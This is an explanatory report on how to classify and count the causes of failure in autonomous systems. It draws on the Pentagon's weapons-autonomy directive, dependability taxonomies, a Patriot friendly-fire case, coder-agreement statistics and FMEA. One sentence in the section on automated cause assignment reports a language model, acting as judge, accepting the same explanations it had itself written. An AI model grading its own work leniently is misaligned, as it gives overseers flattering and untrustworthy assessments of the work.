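# Classifying the causes of failure in autonomous systems and measuring how often each occurs

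## What counts as a failure, a cause and a rate

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving taxis, undersea survey robots, software agents that work through jobs on a computer, and some weapons. Their failures have causes as different as a worn bearing and a forged radio signal. Engineers, regulators and armed forces classify these causes, and many also want to know how often each one occurs so that they can decide where to focus testing and whether a system is fit for use. Both the classification and the rates depend on definitions that are easy to leave vague.

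The United States military has kept one such list, almost unchanged, since 2012. It stands in the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and sets policy for weapons that select or engage targets with some degree of autonomy. The department defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Eleven causes follow, if cyber-attack and supply-chain infiltration count as one entry. The glossary has no examples, so picture an imaginary drone that flies to a chosen area, searches for enemy air-defence radars and attacks those it finds. Each cause could undo its mission differently:

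- Human error: a planner mistypes one digit of the search area's coordinates.
- Faulty human-machine interaction: the control screen shows "armed" and "standby" in nearly the same colour, and a trained operator takes one for the other.
- Malfunctions: the motor that moves a tail fin seizes in flight.
- Communications degradation: a ridge blocks the radio link, and an order to turn back arrives too late.
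- Software coding errors: one routine supplies height in feet to another that expects metres.
- Enemy cyber-attacks or infiltration into the industrial supply chain: an intruder edits the file of radar signatures, or a supplier's employee plants an altered chip.
- Jamming: a transmitter drowns the satellite navigation signal in noise, and the drone loses its position.
- Spoofing: a transmitter imitates the satellites, and the drone computes a position that is wrong but looks sound.
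- Decoys: a cheap emitter on a trailer sends out the same pulses as a real radar and draws the attack.
- Other enemy countermeasures or actions: the radar crew switches off its set whenever a drone comes near.
- Unanticipated situations on the battlefield: a civilian airfield has just installed a weather radar whose pulses resemble the military ones, and nobody planning the mission had thought of it.

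The words "including, but not limited to" precede the list, so the department does not claim that it is complete. The last entry serves as a residual category, which covers every failure that fits no other category. A proper cause category is a class of causes with a written rule for deciding whether a failure belongs to it, and the directive contains no such rules.

"Actual or perceived" makes the definition much broader. If the operator's screen freezes while the drone flies on correctly, and the operator calls off the attack, the directive's wording makes this a failure because the operator perceived a loss of function. Including such cases is sensible, since a crew has little use for a weapon it wrongly believes to be broken. But the total then depends partly on what people notice and believe, so two crews with the same equipment could report different numbers. A usable count requires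 a tighter definition of failure as an event in which a system does not deliver its intended function, judged by a criterion, broad or narrow, that is stated before the counting starts.

The directive is chiefly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines separately from failures. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. Many failures don't involve one. The drone with the seized fin, for example, may crash in an empty field. But the glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets", since a drone that never fired would avoid unintended engagements but fail its missions. Anyone quoting a failure rate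 for a weapon therefore has to say whether they counted failures or unintended engagements.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), lists the same causes in the same order, with trivial differences of wording ("human-machine interaction failures" became "faulty human-machine interaction"). Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two texts and interpreted the repeated list as continued recognition of the weaknesses and risks of autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision to reporters, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change".

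A few of the edits matter more for measuring failures than that remark suggests. The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as a use of force "resulting in damage" to the wrong persons or objects, and the 2023 text drops the requirement of damage. If the drone fires at a bus and misses, leaving a hole in a field, the shot is an unintended engagement under the newer wording but arguably not under the older, so the same logbook could yield two different counts. The 2023 text also adds the sentence about acceptable levels.

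The department also lowered what it expects of testing. In 2012 testing, training and doctrine were to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. Since 2023 they are to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. The new standard is perhaps more realistic, because no finite set of tests can ensure that a complex weapon will work. In principle, testers can also express their degree of confidence as a number.

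### Requirements without rates

The directive comes close to requiring such numbers. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, a duty that the 2012 version did not include. The same official oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements". For the AI elements, officials are instead to write testable requirements for carrying out the department's AI ethical principles and its responsible-AI strategy, and testers are to verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". A fin motor can be required to survive a thousand hours, but it is harder to say what an equivalent requirement would be for software that has learned to recognise radars from pictures.

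The department is more specific about testing. Weapons have to function in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a trial against an opponent that does not adapt fails to meet the requirement. Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when a system's parts interact with each other and their surroundings. Before a weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, reviewers must verify that a monitoring regime will detect changes in environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures.

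The directive gives no failure rates. It does not record how often each cause has occurred, set a limit on how often each may occur, or define "acceptable" or "sufficient" with a figure. This is not unusual for a policy document, and the papers of individual weapons programmes may contain thresholds. But readers cannot tell from the list alone whether spoofing is more or less common than coding errors.

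The Pentagon may not be gathering the data needed to calculate such rates. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The survey also concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not the directive. The result is still a poor sign, because nobody can count failures in service without monitoring.

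A defence bill drafted by a US Senate committee would help by setting up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill was not law on 17 November 2026. A briefing published that day by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout* (2026), described it as stalled and said committee staff were negotiating a compromise with the House.

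Directive 3000.09 may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. That slightly overstates the change, since the 2012 text already required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify the directive within five years. Bondar and Mande also want the update to cover the software that chooses targets and assigns drones to them, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. Adopting that proposal would change which systems are counted when calculating a failure rate.

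Limited public searches up to 4 December 2026 found no reissued text, though it may have been reissued without an announcement. Anyone who needs the wording in force can check the Pentagon's directives website. Until a new text appears, the 2023 list is the one to use.

### From fault to failure

In a list like the Pentagon's, the word "cause" covers too many different things. Computer scientists use more precise terms, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that is wrong and may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

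The drone with the feet-and-metres mistake shows the chain:

1. The fault is the missing conversion between two routines. It has sat in the code since the day a programmer wrote it, and it is dormant as long as the drone flies over flat country with terrain avoidance switched off.
2. One day the route crosses hills, and terrain avoidance comes on. The drone is 900 feet above sea level, about 274 metres. The routine stores the height as 900 metres. That wrong value is the error.
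3. A 400-metre hill lies ahead. The routine computes 500 metres of clearance, and the drone flies into the slope. That is the failure.

A fault can cause an error without causing a failure. If the software had compared its stored height with the satellite reading, it could have detected the wrong value and climbed, avoiding the failure. Counts of bugs in the code, wrong values in the logs and crashes therefore measure different things.

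The chain also repeats at each level of a system. When an altimeter stops working, that is a failure of the altimeter but a fault in the drone as a whole, and a second altimeter may compensate for it. A fault is any defect or condition, inside or outside the system, that can lead to a failure, so a jamming signal is also a fault.

Avizienis and his co-authors also point out that a system can fail either by departing from its specification or because the specification did not properly describe what people wanted. The drone that attacks the airfield's weather radar may match its specification exactly, if that specification was to attack any emitter with a certain pulse pattern. In terms of the Pentagon's phrase "as intended or designed", the drone performed as designed but not as intended. Searching the code for a bug will not explain that failure, because the mistake is in the specification.

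Faults also differ in whether every copy of a machine has them. A random failure comes from physical wear or chance breakdown, and can affect one of two identical drones but not the other. A systematic fault is a defect in design or code that is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever a triggering input occurs. The seized fin motor is usually a random failure, unless the whole batch has a bad design, while the missing conversion is a systematic fault.

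Flying a hundred drones along the same flat route tests the fin motors a hundred times but reveals almost nothing about the missing conversion, because all hundred drones have that fault and none meets a hill. A systematic fault can still have a rate, but the rate depends on how often the triggering input occurs, so it describes the drone and its surroundings together.

A learned component, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from written rules, does not fit this scheme well. An example is an image classifier trained on thousands of pictures of radars. Every copy normally has the same internal numbers and makes the same mistake on the same picture, which looks like a systematic fault. But engineers cannot trace the mistake to a missing line of code. They can observe the failure and often reproduce it, but may still be unable to say what the fault is, except that training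 produced the wrong behaviour for that kind of picture.

### Exposure and base rate

A count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which they occurred. Exposure can be measured in hours, miles, missions, runs or, for a software agent, tool calls (single uses of an outside program). The base rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure in a stated population of systems and conditions. If the imaginary drones fly 2,000 four-hour missions and fail four times, the base rate is 0.2% per mission (4/2,000), or one failure per 2,000 flight hours (4/8,000). Both figures are correct, but the choice of unit could change how these drones rank against drones that fly ten-hour missions.

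"Stated conditions" is the part people most often omit. Makers of self-driving vehicles use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. NSPM-11 uses the same boundary in its definitions. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions", while robustness extends to circumstances "outside intended operating conditions". A base rate measured on sunny test ranges is evidence of reliability in those conditions, but it may be weak evidence of robustness in fog.

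The way to handle mixed conditions is to split the rate. The conditional failure probability is the chance that the system fails once a given condition is present. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 missions met jamming and that three of the four failures happened on those. The conditional failure probability under jamming is then 3/100, or 3%, against 1/1,900, or about 0.05%, without it. The overall rate is the two added together, each weighted by how often its condition occurs:

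P(failure) = P(jamming) × P(failure | jamming) + P(no jamming) × P(failure | no jamming)

With jamming on 5% of missions, this gives the 0.2% measured above. (Four failures are too few to make any of these figures very reliable, but the arithmetic would be the same with more.) If the same drones were sent to a front where the enemy jams half of all missions, and the two conditional probabilities held, the overall rate would rise to about 1.5%, more than seven times the old figure, even though no drone had developed a new fault.

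## Turning a named cause into a testable category

Splitting a failure rate by condition, as with the drones that met jamming, works only if different people would classify the same failures under jamming. The Pentagon's list is not enough to ensure that they would.

Suppose a transmitter near the front imitates the navigation satellites, and the imaginary drone drifts ten kilometres off course and hits a pylon. This one crash could have up to four defensible entries. The obvious one is spoofing, which is also an enemy countermeasure, as the directive's phrase "other enemy countermeasures" implies. If the navigation software never compared the satellite position with the drone's own motion sensors, an engineer could call the missing check a coding error. And if the planners believed there were no such transmitters in the area, the crash also came from an unanticipated situation.

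The entries overlap because they describe different aspects of a failure. "Human error" and "enemy cyber-attacks" name who acted, while "malfunctions" and "software coding errors" name what broke. "Jamming" describes outside interference, and "unanticipated situations" describes what the designers foresaw rather than the crash itself. Almost any failure can be described in all of these ways. If an army files ten such crashes under spoofing and a navy files ten identical ones under coding errors, the army will seem to need better antennas and the navy better programmers.

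### What a category needs

A testable category starts with a decision rule that someone outside the programme could apply to a file of evidence and answer yes or no. The rule has to specify what kind of evidence settles the question, because "the enemy jammed the drone" is a guess unless somebody recorded the radio spectrum. Testers also need a way to induce the condition, since one that occurs once in a thousand missions will probably not occur in a test programme of fifty.

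The unit of exposure should match the cause. A fin motor wears out with flight hours, but a decoy can fool the drone only when one is present. Decoy failures per flight hour would therefore mostly reflect how many decoys the enemy used. Coders also need a rule for failures with several causes.

The table applies these requirements to the whole list. Its rules and tests are a proposal and do not come from the directive, although the Department of Defense requires repeated cyber testing of weapons. Cyber-attack and supply-chain infiltration have separate rows because testers would induce them in different ways.

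| Cause | Decision rule | Evidence that settles it | Way to induce it in a test | Unit of exposure | If there are several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | A person departed from a written procedure or entered a wrong value, and the display showed the true state | Procedure, input log, screen recording | Plant wrong values in mission plans and count those that checkers miss | Plans written or operator actions | If the display misled the person, use the next row instead |
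| Faulty human-machine interaction | A trained operator acted on a false picture that the display created or left uncorrected | Screen recording, interviews, repeat trials with other crews | Hide a fault from crews in a simulator | Operator decisions | Also code the fault that the display hid |
| Malfunctions | A part that once met its specification stopped doing so | Bench test of the part, maintenance record | Disable or degrade the part on a rig or in flight | Flight hours or operating cycles | Also code any design flaw that let one broken part end the mission |
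| Communications degradation | A needed message came late, garbled or not at all, and no enemy transmission explains it | Link logs from both ends, spectrum recording | Weaken, delay or cut the link | Hours in which the mission depends on the link | If an enemy transmitter explains the loss, code jamming only |
| Software coding errors | The code departs from its written specification, and corrected code removes the failure on replay | Code, specification, replay of the logged inputs | Feed in rare inputs, and plant known bugs to see how many the tests catch | Runs, or occurrences of the triggering input | Also code the outside condition that triggered the error |
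| Enemy cyber-attacks | An intruder changed data, code or commands through a computer interface | Access logs, comparison of files with trusted copies | Hire a team to attack a copy of the system | Attack attempts or hours connected | Also code the weakness that let the intruder in |
| Supply-chain infiltration | Somebody altered a part or program before delivery | Comparison with a trusted sample, purchase records | Slip altered parts into a batch and count those that inspectors miss | Parts delivered | Also code the failed inspection |
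| Jamming | A hostile transmission drowned a signal the system needed | Spectrum recording, receiver noise level | Transmit noise at a set power on a test range | Missions under jamming | Also code spoofing if the jammer prepared the way for it |
| Spoofing | A receiver accepted a hostile imitation of a navigation or control signal | Raw receiver data, an independent record of position | Feed the receiver simulated satellite signals | Missions under spoofing | Also code a missing check that the specification required |
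| Decoys | The system selected an object that the enemy had made to resemble a target | Sensor recording, inspection of the object | Place decoys among real targets | Decoys encountered | Imitation targets count here and imitation navigation signals under spoofing |
| Other enemy countermeasures | A deliberate enemy act defeated the mission, and no row above covers it | Sensor recordings, intelligence reports | Let an opposing team choose its own tactics | Missions against an opponent | Use only after trying every row above |
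| Unanticipated situations | No other row fits | Hazard analysis and test plan dated before the mission | Ask outsiders who have not read the hazard analysis to design trials | Missions | Record separately whether the hazard analysis listed the condition |

Most of the last column follows a several-cause rule, under which one failure can count in several categories. The category counts add up to more than the number of failures, so their sum doesn't give an overall failure rate. A single-cause rule puts each failure in exactly one category, so the counts add up to the number of failures, but it discards the other causes.

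The bottom row, unanticipated situations, is the most awkward to test because testers can't plan a situation without anticipating it. Situations devised by outsiders are only a substitute. After a crash, almost everyone can recall having worried about something like it, so the evidence has to be dated. The directive helps a little because it requires a new senior review if a weapon's intended environments or the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, so somebody presumably has to write down which environments and countermeasures are expected.

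### Sorting faults by attributes

A flat list isn't the only option. Avižienis and colleagues, who wrote the standard definitions of fault, error and failure, also classify each fault by eight attributes with two values each:

- phase: it arose during development or during use
- boundary: it lies inside the system or outside it
- origin: it is natural or human-made
- dimension: it affects hardware or software
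- objective: somebody meant harm or nobody did
- intent: the person acted deliberately or by mistake
- capability: the person had an accident or lacked the competence for the job
- persistence: it is permanent or transient

Intent and objective differ. A programmer who leaves out a check to save processing time acts deliberately but without malice.

Eight two-way attributes allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Many make no sense, since lightning, for example, has no objective, intent or competence. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely combinations and say that more may be found. One of their examples is an exploit, a script that uses a weakness in a program to break into it. Running the exploit is a malicious, human-made, external software fault that occurs during use. The weakness, such as a missing check on the length of an input, is typically a permanent, non-malicious, internal software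 fault introduced during development. They code the exploit and the weakness as separate faults because an external fault usually needs an internal vulnerability to do harm.

The same reasoning settles the argument over the spoofed drone. The false signal is one fault (external, malicious, transient), and the software's missing comparison with the motion sensors is another (internal, non-malicious, permanent). Analysts can therefore record both spoofing and bad software as causes, and the army and the navy can each count either one.

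Attributes also help when data are scarce. Forty failures spread over 31 classes would leave many classes with one case or none, but an analyst can ignore seven of the attributes and compare internal with external faults.

Some attributes are hard to code, however. Avižienis and colleagues accept that distinguishing incompetence from accident may require a board of inquiry or a court. None of the eight attributes records whether the designers had foreseen the fault, so keeping "unanticipated" would mean adding a ninth. Even a fault whose attributes are all coded correctly may not have affected the outcome.

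### Removing a cause to see what changes

To check whether something made a difference, people usually ask what would have happened without it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) shows that this question has two versions with different answers. Its main example is a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track full of obstacles. When the car crashes, an engineer may want to reproduce the crash or to avoid it.

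Let V be the set of all obstacles on the track, and let O(S) equal 1 if the car crashes in the same way when only the obstacles in S are present. Then:

- A *sufficient explanation* is a set S with O(S) = 1, such that no smaller part of S also gives 1. The engineer starts from an empty track and adds obstacles until the crash comes back.
- A *necessary explanation* is a set N with O(V without N) = 0, such that removing only part of N would not do. The engineer starts from the full track and takes obstacles away until the crash stops.

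In one of their scenes the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, so obstacle 3 looks like a cause. Yet if the engineer removes obstacle 3 from the full track, the car still crashes, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are enough as well. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two alone do not cause the crash. (So does removing obstacle 6, but Yaacov and colleagues set that answer aside as uninteresting.)

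An investigator coding failures who asks "would it have happened without this?" about one factor at a time would wrongly rule out both obstacle 1 and obstacle 3. Factors that can substitute for each other have to be removed together. Even when the test identifies a factor as a cause, removing it may not prevent a crash, because O falls to 0 whenever the car no longer fails in the same way, including when it crashes into something else.

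Yaacov and colleagues also measure each factor's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the factor. Obstacles 1 and 3 therefore each get 1/2. An analyst could use these numbers to weight several causes of one failure, though they need not add up to 1.

Finding a necessary explanation can take thousands of simulated runs, because 19 obstacles form more than 500,000 possible sets. Yaacov and colleagues guided their search with estimated responsibility, and it took between 52 and 2,305 runs across tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles. Trying the sets in order of size took between 159 and 3,169 runs. In one of their two simulators the difference was sometimes small, for example 324 runs against 340. These tests also require a system that engineers can run again with one thing changed. After a real accident, investigators usually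 have to judge from the evidence what would have happened otherwise.

### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

The Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing its crew of two. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's system mistook the descending aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery queried the aircraft through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

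An RAF board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. For each, the table gives the board's conclusion and the category that would fit under the proposed rules.

| Contributory factor | What the board concluded about its effect | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, of which its crew knew nothing | An encrypted ("Mode 4") reply would have prevented the engagement | Malfunctions, and faulty human-machine interaction for the missing warning |
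| Patriot doctrine and training taught crews to fire early and trust the system | If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft | Faulty human-machine interaction |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | With a wider picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft | Communications degradation |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for unencrypted ("Mode 1") IFF | This increased the probability of the accident | Communications degradation, if the poor links kept the codes from arriving |
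| The computer used very broad criteria, based on missiles from all over the world | The criteria should have been much tighter, to match the known Iraqi threat | None |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft | None |
| Whoever wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the Patriots' positions | The aircraft might otherwise have taken a different route | None |
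| Instructions on flying without IFF were misleading | The published summary gives no specific effect | None |

Under the decision rules, "human error" does not apply, because the people who fired the missile complied with their rules of engagement. As far as the summary shows, "software coding errors" does not apply either, because the computer applied the criteria programmed into it.

Half of the factors fit no other category and end up in "unanticipated situations", where they don't belong. The RAF already had procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, wrote that the poor performance of Mode 4 was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown it. The directive's list lacks a category for faulty specifications and instructions. A factor could be assigned to this category if people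 and machines did what the documents required and the documents were wrong for the situation.

The eighth factor is weaker than the rest. The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed, so clearer instructions for handling a failed IFF probably would not have saved them.

If the record allows only one cause, three reasonable rules for choosing it can put the same accident in three different categories. A coder who picks the last wrong step before the launch will choose faulty human-machine interaction, since the crew acted on a false symbol on their screen. Picking the factor with the strongest counterfactual leads to the IFF malfunction, the only factor whose absence the board said would have prevented the engagement. A coder who picks the oldest fault may well choose the broad criteria, which fall under the missing category.

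Asking for the "immediate cause" does not help much. The board answered that a Patriot missile destroyed the aircraft, which only restates the event. The defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that the immediate cause was the misidentification of the aircraft, and added that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin (2004)). The Register's headline, *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004), emphasised the system, while The Independent's, *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado*, emphasised IFF. FlightGlobal (2004) listed four key factors, all on the Patriot side. A database built from headlines would have recorded different causes for the same event.

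Under a several-cause rule, the shootdown counts once each under malfunctions, faulty human-machine interaction, communications degradation and, if the scheme has that category, faulty specifications. Recording all of these is more useful for prevention. If "malfunction" were the only recorded cause, the remedy would seem to be a more reliable power supply, but the officer who reviewed the inquiry also recommended a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail. Coders should also note their confidence, since the Defense Science Board said there were often too few data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

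Some safety engineers object to classifying and counting the causes of failure at all. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) re-examined the shootdown using a method developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, which treats an accident as a loss of control across an organisation rather than a chain of component failures. McCarthy concluded that the shootdown resulted directly from misclassifying the aircraft and failing to identify it as friendly. He also repeated Leveson's criticism that risk calculations treat the events that start an accident as independent when they often share a source.

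In the Tornado case, the missing communications equipment limited the crew's view of the airspace, and the board believed that it may also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get. Multiplying separate probabilities for those two problems would therefore understate the chance of having both. This is a good reason to record causes together and to be careful about multiplying their probabilities, but counting them is still useful.

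The failure rate in this case also depends heavily on the unit of exposure. Patriots fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents during the campaign, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave the rate as 18% of engagements. That matches two out of eleven, if the other nine are the ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights, which makes the rate about one per 20,500 flights. A commander would want the rate per engagement when deciding whether to trust a battery that is about to fire, while a pilot would use the rate per flight to judge the risk of the next one.

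### Measuring whether coders agree

Another reader might code the Tornado's eight factors differently, for instance by filing the crew's training under faulty instructions. Before anyone calculates a rate, it makes sense to have two people code the same failures separately and compare the results. The simplest comparison is the share of cases on which they agree, but this flatters them, because two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for that:

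κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two coders sort 100 failures into "software" and "other":

| | Coder B: software | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
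| Coder A: software | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: other | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

1. They agree on 30 + 50 = 80 failures, so p_o = 0.80.
2. Each coder says "software" for 40% of the failures. By chance both would say it for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them, and both would say "other" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so p_e = 0.52.
3. κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58.

The coders achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance agreement. They agreed on only 30 of the 50 failures that at least one of them attributed to software. Both would still report that software caused 40% of the failures, so a reader who saw only that figure would think they agreed completely.

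The same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when a category is rare. If both coders said "software" for 5 failures and "other" for 75, and again split 20 disagreements evenly, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would fall to about 0.22. Several entries in the directive's list are probably rare in peacetime testing, so raw agreement would make the coding look more reliable than it is. If the rule allows several causes per failure, the coders can calculate a separate kappa for each category by treating it as a yes-or-no question.

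Kappa measures how much coders agree beyond chance, not whether they are right, so two coders from the same office can make the same mistakes and still score 1. If analysts have a set of cases with trusted answers, they can measure how often coders confuse one category with another and use those error rates to correct the estimated frequency of each category.

### Automated cause assignment

Reading logs takes time, so companies have begun to use language models for it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this on driverless mining trucks from Volvo Autonomous Solutions. An investigation there often starts with a short ticket like "the truck stopped unexpectedly", a time that may be off by minutes, and several gigabytes of recordings.

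The system first rewrites the ticket to contain only symptoms and sets aside any theory from the person who filed it. Conventional software then picks out the unusual signals, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Up to five agents look for causes separately, each with its own method. One, for example, builds a fault tree, which works back from the failure through the combinations of events that could have produced it. Only one agent receives the theory from the ticket. The system then merges matching explanations and ranks them, with a bonus for those that several agents reached independently.

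Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents with known fixes and compared it with a single agent using the same model and tools. The system's top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for the single agent. For the exact function, the counts were 6 and 4. The system cost about $8.69 per incident and the single agent $0.94. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that a gap of two cases could be due to chance.

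A system can find the right file without explaining the failure. Two engineers from the truck software team, working separately with the fix in front of them, rated the system's top three explanations on a written five-point scale. One engineer accepted an explanation in 9 of the 12 cases and the other in 4. Both did so in 4 cases, only one did in 5, and neither did in 3. The observed agreement is 7/12 and chance agreement is 5/12, so kappa is about 0.29. (Seegers and colleagues report a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.33 for the individual ratings.) Much of the disagreement came from a difference in strictness, because the stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other had rejected. With only one rater, the study could have reported a success rate of 75% or 33%, depending on which engineer did the rating.

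Seegers and colleagues used language models as judges, but this did not settle the question. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted explanations in the same nine cases as the lenient engineer, but it had written those explanations itself. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted explanations in five cases.

The separate handling of the reporter's theory seems worth copying, even on paper forms. In one case, a truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs drove onto it. The reporter blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's explanations focused on it too. An agent that had not seen the theory found the real fault. When the truck briefly exceeded the limit, its search for undrivable ground switched off. In another case, though, only the agent that had the reporter's theory found the explanation that both engineers gave full marks. The record should therefore include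 the theory in a separate box.

These results are little evidence of how well the system can sort failures into categories like the Pentagon's. A software patch had fixed each of the 12 incidents, so the system had to find the faulty code but never had to decide whether the cause was software, a worn part, a jammer or an operator's mistake. A tool that always answered "software" would have chosen the right category in all 12 cases.

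## Methods for producing a list of causes

The decision rules in the previous section sort failures into existing categories. Engineers also need to name possible causes before anything has failed, and three common methods help them do this. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system, fault tree analysis from an unwanted event, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from the commands that control the system.

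An imaginary delivery drone can illustrate all three. It has a satellite receiver and a camera that matches the ground below to a stored map, and it can fly using either one to determine its position. If both fail, its flight computer must land it at once, using an altimeter to measure its height above the ground. One power regulator supplies the receiver, the camera and the altimeter.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

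Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, carry out FMEA in five steps:

1. Divide the system into parts, including software.
2. Write down what each part is for.
3. List the ways each part can fail (its failure modes), with their causes and their effects on the system.
4. Score each failure mode for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, or RPN.
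5. Decide how to prevent the failure or limit the harm.

The table shows part of an FMEA for the drone, with invented scores from 1 to 10. A high detection score means the problem is hard to notice in time.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Gives no position | The camera takes over | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Camera | Lens fogs up | The receiver takes over | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
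| Power regulator | Output drops to zero | Receiver, camera and altimeter all stop | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Altimeter | Reads five metres too high | The drone hits the ground hard in an emergency landing | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Parcel latch | Sticks | The drone brings the parcel back | 2 | 8 | 4 | 64 |

FMEA is good at making people look at every part, and someone who knows the drone could add many more rows to the table. But as Sulaman and colleagues note, it considers only one cause of an effect at a time. The receiver and the camera get low severity scores because each backs up the other, and no row covers a flight in which both fail for separate reasons.

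### Why the risk priority number misleads

The three scores are ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, therefore call multiplying the scores mathematically flawed. In the drone's table, a latch that delays a parcel has the same RPN as an altimeter error that wrecks the drone. Both rank above the regulator, which can disable three parts at once.

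Shebl and colleagues also list problems that the reliability engineer Bowles had identified. On 10-point scales the RPN can run from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 different values are possible, and 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations of scores. The effect of a one-point change also depends on which score changes. One more point for occurrence would raise the regulator's RPN from 54 to 81, the highest in the table, while one more point for severity would raise it only to 60, still below the latch's.

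People scoring the same failure mode often disagree by far more than one point. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a UK radiotherapy centre where staff first scored 34 failure modes individually. For 17 of them, the scores on at least one scale varied by more than 5 points.

Another problem with the scale that Sulaman and colleagues used is that the occurrence score rises only fivefold, from 1 to 5, while the probability it stands for rises 5,000-fold, from 0.01% to 50%. Their paper also defines the detection score in one direction and applies it in the opposite one. They gave an attacker who imitates a measuring device the maximum severity score, but the resulting RPN was 15, the lowest of their 21 entries. They acknowledge that this number is misleading.

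A team can avoid most of this by estimating occurrence as failures per mission and keeping severity in its own column, so that rare but catastrophic failures stay visible.

### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree begins with one unwanted event, and the analyst keeps asking what could bring it about. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For the drone, with invented probabilities:

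- Top event: the drone loses navigation and does not land safely (AND)
  - It has no usable position (AND)
    - the satellite receiver fails: 0.001 per mission
    - the camera navigation fails: 0.001 per mission
  - The emergency landing fails (OR)
    - the software does not notice the loss: 0.008 per emergency landing
    - the altimeter fails: 0.002 per emergency landing

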